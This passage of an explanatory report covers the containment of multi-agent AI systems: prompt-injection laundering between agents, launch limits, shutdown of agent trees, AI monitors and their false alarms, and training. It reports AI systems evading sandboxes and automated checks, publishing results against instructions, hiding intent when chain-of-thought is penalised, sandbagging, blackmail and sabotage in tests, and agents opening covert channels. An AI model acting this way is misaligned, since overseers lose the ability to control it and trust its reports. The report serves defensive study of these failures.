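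Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that some request can trigger it in any hierarchy of two or more agents where a tool returns untrusted data, provided the agents can pass on what their tools return. Most useful hierarchies meet that condition.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. One holds the instruction, which the interpreter rejects if any of it depends on a tool's output. The other holds the labelled untrusted values, and the receiving agent's planner never sees their contents. In the example, the notification agent would learn that it had to send some content to a colleague, and would plan how to do so without reading it.

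The researchers tested multi-CaMeL on five models, with 949 attacks for each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Older models account for most of the improvement. Without protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable, since attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model in large tests.

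On a separate set of multi-step professional tasks, running CaMeL on every agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Splitting the messages lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest models. A company that already accepts the lower completion rate from CaMeL therefore has little reason not to split its messages too. The experiments used no rules about where data may go, so they measure how well the design protects the plan, but not how well it handles data such as a false price.

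### Limits on launching agents

An orchestrator can also cause trouble by launching too many agents, even if each one is well isolated. If every agent launches five more and this continues for three levels, the total is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents, including the first. Each kind of limit changes this total differently.

| Limit | Agents that run |
|---|---|
| None | 156 |
| Two levels below the first agent | 31 |
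| One level | 6 |
| Two children per agent | 15 |
| 20 sub-agents alive at once | Up to 156 in total, but no more than 21 at a time |
| 15-minute lifetime for each agent | Up to 156 |
| Total budget that pays for 50 agents | 50 |

Limits on depth and on children per agent work best against runaway growth because they reduce the number of agents at every later level. A limit on how many agents run at once protects the computer from overload, but new agents can keep starting as old ones finish. If the software makes launches wait for a free place, this limit can also cause a jam in which agents fill every place while waiting for children that cannot start.

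A lifetime limits how long each agent runs, but the whole group can run longer. If every child gets a fresh 15 minutes and each agent launches its children just before its own time runs out, the last agents finish an hour after the first one started. If a child has to stop when its parent's time runs out, as with the credentials in Muruaga's narrowing rule, all 156 agents stop within 15 minutes.

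A total computing budget is the most general limit because it applies to any arrangement of agents. Like any budget that several agents draw on at once, it needs either a shared ledger or a fixed share for each agent.

### The limits in two products

Claude Code and Codex both limit launches by default, though Codex's documentation is from mid-2026 and its settings may have changed since.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
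|---|---|---|
| Levels below the main agent | 3 | 1 |
| Alive at once | 20 sub-agents | 6 agent threads |
| Total launched in a session | No limit | None listed |
| Lifetime | Optional limit on the number of turns | 30 minutes per sub-agent in batch jobs |
| Spending | Optional limit in dollars | None listed |

Claude Code doesn't check its limit of 20 running sub-agents when it resumes a finished one, so the number running can rise above 20, and it doesn't enforce the limit at all in a mode called ultracode. The spending limit, which has covered sub-agents since July, is stricter. When a session reaches it, Claude Code launches no more sub-agents and stops those running in the background.

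Developers are still adjusting these numbers. Anthropic (2026) first let sub-agents launch their own sub-agents in June, up to five levels deep. By late July it had turned this off by default and added the limit on how many can be active at once, as Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) reported. The default has since risen to three levels. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, has instead gone from one level to five. With its default of five active children per agent, five levels would allow a tree of 3,906 agents, although OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* also lists a default limit of eight running at once.

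Claude Code and Codex both pass permissions from parent to child, but neither follows the narrowing rule strictly. A sub-agent in Claude Code starts with most of the main agent's tools, and the user can remove some of them. But if the user has turned off permission prompts for the main agent, Claude Code also turns them off for every sub-agent, even one with a stricter setting. Codex does the same with sandbox and approval settings that the user changes during a session. Under the narrowing rule, the stricter setting would apply.

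A Claude Code user can also connect a sub-agent to an outside service that the main agent cannot use directly. This keeps the service's descriptions out of the main agent's context, but it can give the sub-agent access that its parent lacks. OpenClaw applies the narrowing rule to sandboxes, so an agent inside a sandbox cannot launch one outside it. It is looser with credentials, because every sub-agent can fall back on a shared set of logins.

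### Shutting down a whole tree of agents

The negotiating agent that kept making offers after the company shut down the orchestrator was an orphan, a sub-agent that keeps running after its parent stops. This happens because each sub-agent runs in its own loop and may need nothing from its parent until it has a result to report.

Recursive shutdown stops an agent along with the agents it launched, the agents those launched, and so on. To make this possible, the software records which agent launched which. It should block new launches before stopping any agents, because otherwise an agent could launch another before the shutdown order reaches it.

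In Cloudflare's system, stopping or deleting a sub-agent also stops or deletes all of its descendants. But a sub-agent can also start a workflow, a job that runs separately, and the parent does not automatically list or control those jobs. A Claude Code sub-agent can leave a command running after its turn ends. An engineer who wants a complete shutdown therefore has to track the programs that agents start, as well as the agents.

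A shutdown can also partly fail. When a user resets a conversation in OpenClaw, the software first cancels any unfinished sub-agents. If it cannot cancel them all, it reports the failure and keeps the conversation so the user can look for the remaining sub-agents and try again. Clearing the conversation first could leave sub-agents running without anyone knowing.

Features that help agents recover from crashes can undo a shutdown. An earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation, *Sub-agents*, describes how the program messages sub-agents interrupted by a restart and tells them to resume. Any software that does this has to record which agents someone stopped on purpose. Claude Code, for example, lets a message from the main agent restart a sub-agent that the main agent stopped, but not one that the user has just stopped.

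A sub-agent can be given a limited lifetime in case the order to stop never arrives, perhaps because the network failed or the orchestrator's computer crashed with the only record of its children. The computer running the sub-agent ends it at the set time without further instructions. With a 30-minute lifetime, an orphaned negotiating agent has at most 30 minutes to commit the company to buying unwanted chairs. For longer tasks, the parent can renew a short lifetime every few minutes, so that the child stops soon after its parent does. In the earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation, sub-agents had no time limit unless the user set one.

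None of these methods works on agents that other organisations control, and stopping every agent in a market would require rules that bind all their owners. A record of launches would also leave out any copy that an AI system made of itself on somebody else's computer.

### What containment costs

Limits on launching sub-agents slow down work that could be done in parallel. If 155 independent tasks take ten minutes each, 155 sub-agents finish them in ten minutes, while 20 sub-agents at a time take 80 minutes. Developers reply that users can raise the limits, and that more agents are not always better. OpenAI advises keeping Codex at one level of nesting unless a task needs more, because deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated launches that use more money, time and computing power.

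Isolated agents also lose context. A negotiating agent that starts afresh may have no record that the manager has already rejected one of the suppliers, unless the orchestrator includes this in the task. Claude Code and OpenClaw both offer a fork, a sub-agent that begins with a copy of its parent's whole conversation. A fork also receives any hidden instruction that the parent has read, so it loses much of the protection of a separate context. OpenClaw recommends using forks sparingly, while Claude Code lets the main agent start one on its own by default.

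Central controls create single points of failure. All of OpenClaw's sub-agents share one gateway process, and if it restarts, reports still waiting for delivery are lost. The program retries failed deliveries and resumes interrupted agents, which makes such losses less likely. A hijacked orchestrator is a more serious problem, because it can misdirect every agent below it without breaking any limit. ElBendary proposes separating the agents that act from those that check each action before and after, so that no agent approves its own work. The paper supports this design with arguments and a case study of résumé screening, but not with formal proofs.

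Even these checks mostly concern structure, such as whether a message has the right fields or an agent has reset its memory. A report can pass all of them and still recommend the wrong chairs. ElBendary leaves judgements about content to AI models that can raise an alarm but cannot approve an action.

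## Human review and AI monitors

Permissions, sandboxes and message formats only stop failures that somebody anticipated. The company buying chairs can forbid payments to unknown suppliers, but it would hardly think to forbid searches for an invented contact list, as happened with the agents in the AI Village. Someone reading the agents' shared files might have noticed. Reid and colleagues suggest that a readable record of changes would have made the file look odd, because an agent had created it without a source.

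Supporters of oversight therefore want a monitor to watch agents as they work. A monitor is a person, program or AI model that reviews agents' actions or reasoning and can raise an alarm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that developers also have to watch models in use and be able to pause them, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It bases this on the company's experience with a model that failed in ways the company's tests had not covered.

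### Records, approvals and the power to stop

To oversee agents, reviewers first need a record of what they did. Reid and colleagues recommend logging each agent's actions, messages and intermediate results under a unique identity, so that a reviewer can tell ten identical payment agents apart. They also suggest recording how each agent interpreted what it received. If a search agent reports a $40 price for a seat cushion and the negotiating agent records it as "$40 per chair", the reviewer can see where the mistake happened.

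The company then decides which actions have to wait for a person. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe four triggers from the Singapore government's framework for agents. In the purchasing system, they might work like this:

| Trigger | Action that waits for approval |
|---|---|
| High stakes | Paying the full invoice |
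| Irreversible | Signing an order that the supplier will not cancel |
| Unusual behaviour | Ordering 2,000 chairs when no past order exceeded 300 |
| A limit the user set | Buying from a supplier the manager wants to check first |

The reviewer usually sees the proposed action and can approve, change or reject it. Some products add other checks. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator had a "watch mode", which required the user to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email. Operator also refused some high-risk tasks.

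An AI monitor can check actions that don't wait for human review. Suppose the payment agent sends $900 to an approved supplier, which looks normal. The agents' messages show that the negotiating agent asked for the payment. The payment agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, may show that it noticed there was no approved order and paid anyway. A monitor that also reads the messages and chain of thought is much more likely to spot the problem than one that reads only the action.

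OpenAI has used such a monitor on its own coding agents. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported in March that a model reviewed the agents' tool use and reasoning after each session and sent suspicious cases to people. According to Blockchain News, the reviews took place within 30 minutes of a session ending and covered more than 99.9% of the agents' traffic, and alerts went to the company's safety oversight and security teams. By October, the system's layers were activation probes (small classifiers that check a model's internal calculations for warning signs), a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

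A reviewer who finds a problem also needs the authority to act on it. Reid and colleagues would let reviewers stop an agent, pause the whole workflow, take away tools, undo actions that have not yet taken effect, or hand the work back to people. Casper and colleagues add that these controls should run outside the agent's reach, and that monitoring should not depend on what the agent reports about itself. They describe graduated responses, from slowing an agent down to isolating it to ending it. One negotiation might be paused over a strange price, while the payment agent might lose access to the bank after an attempt to change a supplier's bank details.

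Casper and colleagues make whoever operates the orchestration software responsible for overseeing the whole chain when agents launch sub-agents. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt an AI system with a stop button or something similar, though only if the law classes the system as high-risk.

### Six reviewers for 200 agents

Suppose a company runs 200 agents that each take 30 actions an hour, for a total of 6,000. If 2% of those actions need human approval, people have 120 requests to review each hour. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each request gets through 20 an hour, so the company needs six reviewers at a time. It would need 300 to review every action.

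If one of the six is away, the other five can review 100 requests an hour, and the backlog grows by 20 an hour. After an eight-hour day, 160 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait more than an hour and a half. The five can keep up only by cutting each review to two and a half minutes. This can happen without anyone deciding to lower the standard of review, and the agents' work continues as usual, so managers may not notice.

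Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. When requests exceed it, the software slows the agents down, pauses those doing less important work, or calls in more reviewers. This protects the time each review gets, but gives up some of the speed the company wanted from using agents.

Sorting actions by risk reduces the reviewers' workload more cheaply. Under the same proposal, automated rules handle actions that are low-risk and easy to reverse, and people review those that are irreversible, new, uncertain or likely to affect outsiders. If the company can cut the share of actions that need approval from 2% to 1%, three reviewers are enough. But the company may sort some actions wrongly, and no person will see a dangerous action that it puts in the low-risk group.

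The company can also relax its approval rules as agents build a good record, an approach that Casper and colleagues call graduated autonomy. An agent that has placed 500 small orders without a mistake might no longer need approval for small orders. That record is weak evidence of how it will handle large orders, though, and probably shouldn't count after the company switches the agent to a new model.

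### What the false alarms cost

Suppose an AI monitor reads all 6,000 actions, and one in 10,000 is harmful. On average there are 0.6 harmful actions an hour, or about five in an eight-hour day.

- The monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions, which gives 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 true alarms an hour.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, which gives about 60 false alarms an hour.

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Three people could check all the alarms at the same rate as before, but each would see a real one only about once every five hours.

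A monitor that caught every harmful action would raise only 0.03 true alarms an hour. When harm is this rare, the reviewers' workload depends almost entirely on how often the monitor flags harmless actions. Lowering the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 54 false alarms an hour, but a monitor that needs stronger evidence before it raises an alarm will usually miss more harmful actions.

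Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured this trade-off on records of agents' work that people had labelled for misbehaviour. When the strongest monitors wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless records, they caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on their tasks and around 80% of cases of agents hiding their abilities. Most examples of hidden ability came from models that researchers had told to sabotage a task, so the results may differ for agents that hide their abilities unprompted.

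The 5% applies to whole records of a task, so it would produce fewer false alarms than it might seem. If each of the 200 agents finished one task an hour, the company would get about ten false alarms an hour. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI monitors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but that the models they tested can't practically be used to catch nearly every case. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the records, although they might have complied with a different prompt.

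A company can reduce false alarms by having a second, more careful model check the first model's alarms before they reach a person. If the second model dismisses 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones, reviewers receive six false alarms and 0.54 true ones an hour. About one alarm in 12 is then real, which makes the reviewers' job much more manageable. This works only if the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

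### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and the company investigates whenever either raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, both miss the same action 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time. If they miss exactly the same actions, both miss 10%, and the second monitor has added nothing. For two monitors with the same miss rate p, and a correlation ρ between their misses, the general formula is:

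P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 10% and ρ at 0.5, the result is 5.5%, so a moderate correlation removes half the benefit that independence would bring.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of results, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against a third by chance. In a larger set with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Two models from different companies gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

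These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often two monitors will miss the same harmful action. A monitor that can answer only "harmful" or "harmless" has just one wrong answer available, so two monitors that are both wrong always agree. The company needs to know how often both are wrong about the same action, and it can find that out only by testing its own monitors together. Still, models that share so many misconceptions about exam questions are unlikely to be independent when they judge an agent's work.

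In another experiment, closer to monitoring, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models. The marking model accepted wrong answers when it had made the same mistakes, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A monitor built on the same model as the agents it reviews could likewise accept a bad purchase because it would have made the same one.

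To reduce shared errors, Reid and colleagues advise companies to find out which of their agents share a model, training data or style of prompt, and to vary these, particularly when one model checks another. This should help, since Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common. But they also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A company that buys the two best models may therefore get less independence than it expects. The AI Village used models from several companies and still produced its invented list.

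Taking a vote among models can be less accurate than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct models were sometimes outvoted.

Instead of having monitors vote, a company can investigate whenever any one of them flags an action, so only one monitor has to detect a problem. This causes more false alarms, because each monitor adds its own. In the example above, two monitors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless actions could produce up to 120 false alarms an hour, and 15 monitors could produce up to 900.

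Giving the monitors different evidence may be more useful. One could read the agents' reasoning while another sees only their actions. An ordinary program could compare each invoice with the approved order and last year's prices, and would flag a $40 chair even if every language model in the system rated the price plausible. When several models give opinions, each should answer before seeing the others' answers, because cooperating agents tend to conform.

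### Tired reviewers

Human reviewers are an important check on errors that AI models share, but they get worse at reviewing as they do more of it. Reid and colleagues describe how this happens. Reviewers come to trust the system and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated requests tire them until they approve by reflex. Over the years, they may lose the skills they would need to recognise a bad decision. In the example with 60 false alarms an hour, a reviewer dismisses about 100 alarms for each real one, so dismissing alarms becomes a habit.

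According to Casper and colleagues, two companies that sell agents, Anthropic and Perplexity, also told the US government that approval fatigue was a core vulnerability. Anthropic's usage data is a little more encouraging. Experienced users let more actions through automatically, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble, which is a sensible way to supervise a fast agent. The number of interruptions doesn't measure how many problems they missed.

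A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by adding fake bad requests to the queue, such as an invoice for the wrong number of chairs, and recording whether the reviewer catches them. The software has to block the fake payment if the reviewer approves it. If 2% of requests are fake, a reviewer who handles 160 requests a day will see about 64 fakes in 20 working days. If the reviewer catches 48 of them, the company knows that its human check stops roughly three-quarters of such errors, which is more informative than knowing that a person approved every payment.

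Reid and colleagues also suggest comparing the catch rate under normal load with the rate when reviewers have plenty of time. A large gap means that the workload is causing reviewers to miss errors, and that training them will not help much. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by giving them something to find. But the company can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, so a high catch rate doesn't mean that reviewers would notice new kinds.

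The proposed remedy for lost skills is for people to keep making some decisions themselves. A purchasing clerk who still chooses a few suppliers each week without an agent's help will be better at judging the agent's choices.

### Reasoning scattered over many logs

Even an alert reviewer may be unable to tell what happened. If 200 cushions arrive instead of chairs, the search agent's log records a price, the negotiating agent's log records a successful discount, and the payment agent's log records an invoice that matched the order. The reviewer can explain the mistake only by reading all three logs together. Sometimes no single step is at fault, because steps that were each reasonable combined to cause the harm.

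Reid and colleagues propose that every handoff between agents include a short record for human readers, stating the objective, the sender, the recipient, the task and the relevant background. A reviewer could follow a job through these records and open the full logs only where something looked wrong. Reid and colleagues also propose giving reviewers a diagram of which agents exchanged information, and tools to search and group the logs. A company can test these measures by asking reviewers to reconstruct a finished job and measuring how accurate they are and how long they take.

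If an agent writes the record of its own handoff, the reviewer is relying on the agent's account. Software outside the agent can reliably fill in some fields, such as the sender, time and permissions. It can't check the agent's description of the task as easily, so the record should link to the original messages.

People running large investigations also need AI to read the logs. The independent evaluator METR had to examine about 1,300 transcripts to investigate the July 2026 break-in by agents in an OpenAI test. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Hall and Thompson report that METR spent about $400,000 on AI models to analyse them. METR warned that these models may have made errors it had not caught, and that one of them often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. A reviewer who reads only an AI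 summary could therefore get the agent's own excuse for what it did.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

Much of this depends on agents continuing to reason in words that people and monitors can follow. A model's chain of thought doesn't always reflect how it reached its decision, but it is still useful evidence because models use it to work through problems. Reid and colleagues note that for some tasks, a model has to write down certain steps to succeed.

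Developers can easily ruin a model's chain of thought as evidence of misbehaviour by training on it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that a language model could detect cheating by reading another model's chain of thought. When the researchers penalised the model for its "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued, but the model hid its intent. A model can avoid such a penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it, and training may favour whichever is easier to learn.

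Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping both the monitors' scores and the content of agents' messages out of any signal used to train the agents. The drawback is that a developer who finds misbehaviour through a monitor cannot simply train the model until the alarms stop, though they can still use the finding to fix the software or write a new test. Some pressure to conceal misbehaviour probably remains, because a developer who tries several versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms may be choosing the one that conceals the most.

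Reasoning could also become unreadable even without a monitor. Models write in ordinary language because they learned from human writing, and further training for speed or success on tasks could turn this into a private shorthand. Reid and colleagues call this a collective action problem. A developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable may have to accept slower or weaker agents while its competitors do not. A company that buys the agents has no say in how they were trained, but it can have another program paraphrase messages between them, which removes many hidden signals but not all.

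Meanwhile, developers are relying more heavily on readable reasoning. The measures in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026 after the break-in, included expanding chain-of-thought monitoring.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI described what happened when its staff used a model designed to work alone for very long periods, the same one that had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it had instructions to share a result only inside the company, but it spent an hour getting past the limits of its sandbox and then published the result on a public site.

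In another case, the model found a way around an automated check that had blocked one of its actions. Each step could look acceptable on its own. The model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was getting around the check, so a monitor reading them would have had clear evidence. OpenAI concluded that safeguards have to check where a whole sequence of actions is heading, as well as whether each action is allowed.

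OpenAI paused the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and made it easier for users to inspect a session. The main addition was a monitor that reviews the whole session as it runs. If it detects a possible attempt to bypass a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The system OpenAI described in March reviewed sessions only after they had ended, which would be far too late for a model that works for days.

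OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. An outsider might be more worried by one missed case, in which the model connected to other computers without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI gave no catch rate or false-alarm rate, but said that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it had since reduced unnecessary interruptions.

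Users who receive an alert know what the task was supposed to involve, but they also want it finished and may be too ready to press "continue". In the system from March, suspicious cases went to safety and security staff, who had less of a stake in the result. A company could alert both users and staff, and let users dismiss only minor alerts.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the decision to pause the model but argued that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". The replay doesn't show whether he is right, because it tested the monitor on failures OpenAI already knew about. The weeks without reported serious circumvention are better evidence, but OpenAI had retrained the model when it added the monitor, so the training may have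 contributed as much to the improvement as the monitor did.

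## Training agents to behave well toward other agents

OpenAI fixed its long-running model by retraining it and adding a monitor. The argument for doing both is that outside limits always leave gaps. The permission gateway lets a payment agent send $999 to the wrong approved supplier, and the agents in the July 2026 break-in escaped through previously unknown software flaws. An agent behind the same limits is safer if it doesn't look for gaps and refuses when another agent asks it to use one.

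The effects of training also stay with a model wherever it is used. A company's gateway can't control a seller's agent on the open internet, but the company still gets some protection if that agent runs on a model trained not to pass on hidden instructions.

### Whose instructions count

Developers write down how they want a model to behave and then train it to match. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products on Claude) and users. If another agent fills none of these roles, Claude should treat instructions in its messages as information rather than commands to follow, as it would instructions in a web page or an email.

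When several copies of Claude work together, the orchestrator acts as the operator or user of its sub-agents. They should generally follow its instructions, but what they send back has no authority over it. In the chair-buying system, the rules would work roughly like this:

| Message | Recipient | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator writes "offer up to $45 a chair" | Negotiating agent | An instruction from a principal |
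| The search agent's report includes "pay this supplier today" | Orchestrator | Information |
| A seller's agent asks for the company's maximum price | Negotiating agent | A request it can politely decline |
| A stranger claims to be Anthropic and lifts the spending limit | Payment agent | A claim to distrust |
| The orchestrator passes on an unverified company rule against offers above $40 | Negotiating agent | A limit it can accept without proof, since it asks for more caution |

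Anthropic also wants Claude to be courteous to agents that are courteous in return, and allows it to be suspicious of those that turn hostile. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest with the other side but not represent that side's interests.

The constitution gives less guidance on what an orchestrator owes its sub-agents. Anthropic wants Claude to apply the same values to other AI systems as to humans in the same roles, so some of the rules for operators also apply to orchestrators. For example, an operator cannot give a user more trust than the operator has, which resembles the narrowing rule for permissions. But these rules don't settle whether an orchestrator must tell a negotiating agent that the manager has already rejected a supplier. Anthropic expects to add more detailed guidance for multi-agent systems.

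OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions in a chain of command. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the October revision, in which OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. The earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gave tool output no authority by default, and this included another agent's reply when the software delivered it as a tool result.

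OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't train models to obey only the instructions it considers good for society, because OpenAI would then be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. A chain of command helps an agent deal with a persuasive peer, because the agent can check whether the peer has any authority over it and doesn't have to win the argument.

The October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec added a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, 2026). OpenAI also wants models to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show a model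 what to do in hard cases. For a payment agent, a hard case might be a colleague's plausible claim that the manager has approved a payment by phone.

According to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*, the head of Microsoft AI, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a team to build "humanist" superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people but stays subordinate, controllable and designed to serve human interests. Such an agent would presumably have to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around a rule.

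Anthropic trains its models to rely more on judgement than on rules. Its constitution for Claude argues that rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, and that training a model on a narrow rule can make its character worse more broadly. It favours firm rules where mistakes would do severe harm or where flexibility would invite manipulation. Dealings between agents often meet both conditions, and a hostile agent can try thousands of arguments with little effort. That seems a good reason for firm rules about who may authorise a payment, even in a model that otherwise relies on judgement.

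### Stopping, refusing and telling a person

Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to tell the user if it can't find a proper way to make a program pass its tests as asked, rather than write code that passes them without solving the problem. If Claude declines all or part of a task, it should say so rather than secretly do a worse job, which would be a form of deception. It doesn't have to give its reasons. If Anthropic genuinely asks Claude to stop, it should comply, though it may say that it disagrees.

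They also count it as a fault if Claude checks in more than necessary on simple tasks. If 200 agents asked about every doubt, their reviewers would tire and soon approve everything.

In a multi-agent system, an honest refusal may never reach a person. Suppose the orchestrator tells the negotiating agent to invent a rival offer, and the agent openly refuses. The agent's user is the orchestrator, which could respond by rewording the request and launching another sub-agent. The developer therefore has to train orchestrators to pass refusals on to a person, or the company has to give sub-agents a way to contact a person directly.

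### Environments for training

Developers can train a model to behave well toward other agents by giving it good responses to imitate, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards some of the results. An environment is the setting for such a task, including its tools, files and messages.

In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company describes environments it is building to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. One agent in the July incident had paused because its task didn't cover running code on another company's systems. A peer then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent took this as authorisation. A training environment for the purchasing system could recreate that pressure:

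1. The payment agent's task is to pay one deposit against an approved order.
2. Partway through, the negotiating agent writes that the manager has approved a second payment by phone, and that the supplier will cancel in six minutes.
3. The grader rewards the payment agent if it checks with the manager or declines, but not if it pays.
4. In other runs, the second order is in the approved list, and the grader rewards prompt payment.

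Without the runs in step 4, the agent could earn full marks by refusing everything.

OpenAI is also developing long tasks in which an agent comes across new tools, exposed passwords or persuasive peers, and has to stay within its original task and permissions. Both kinds of environment were still in development in August, and OpenAI gave no results for them.

The company is also expanding its use of graders that reward safe stopping. In the cybersecurity test behind the July incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board.

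Ordinary rewards encourage this persistence. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a finished task and 0 for anything else. On an impossible task, stopping earns nothing, while cheating earns a point whenever the grader misses it. OpenAI's new graders assess how an agent did the task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Suppose stopping now earns s points, the grader catches a fraction d of cheating, and an agent loses 1 point when caught. Cheating then earns an average of (1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d points, so stopping is better when:

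s > 1 − 2d

If stopping earns 0.4 points, the grader has to catch more than 30% of cheating. With a higher reward for stopping, a weaker grader would be enough, but agents could also learn to give up. If the grader can't tell hard tasks from impossible ones, an agent with less than a 40% chance of success already earns more by stopping than by trying honestly.

An agent might also learn to please only the grader. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites OpenAI models that, after extensive reinforcement learning and no safety training, became more likely to side with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of the user or developer. The post does not present this as proof of what caused the July incident. But an agent with this tendency might stop safely only when it expected a grader to reward it for doing so.

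### How far the training carries over

Models don't fully follow even their developers' written rules. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance with the Model Spec was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Developers also cannot build a training environment for every situation, so good behavior depends largely on whether a model applies what it has learned to new situations.

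*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. They then measured how often it misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
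| Examples of good behaviour in dilemmas like those in the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the model also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In each advice example, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model gave advice in line with the constitution. These examples worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas, although they used about 1/28 as much text and looked much less like the test. Claude had rewritten every answer to fit the constitution more closely, and misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped that step.

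The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas close to the test carried over less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A model trained on its developer's own test can therefore get an excellent score and still have the underlying problem.

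In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values if their earlier training documents described different specifications.

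These results are encouraging for training a model's general character, but the test scenarios did not measure how well a model resists persuasion by another agent. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating, which was a large part of the problem in July.

In a variant of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A company that gives its payment agent a new name may therefore lose some of the good behaviour the developer trained into the model, so it should test the agent under that name.

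OpenAI also found that a model's conduct can depend heavily on its setting. A model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI reran the cybersecurity test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. Training can also carry over in unwanted ways. OpenAI trains some agents to work together through an approved messaging tool, and believes this is why agents without the tool began finding other ways to communicate.

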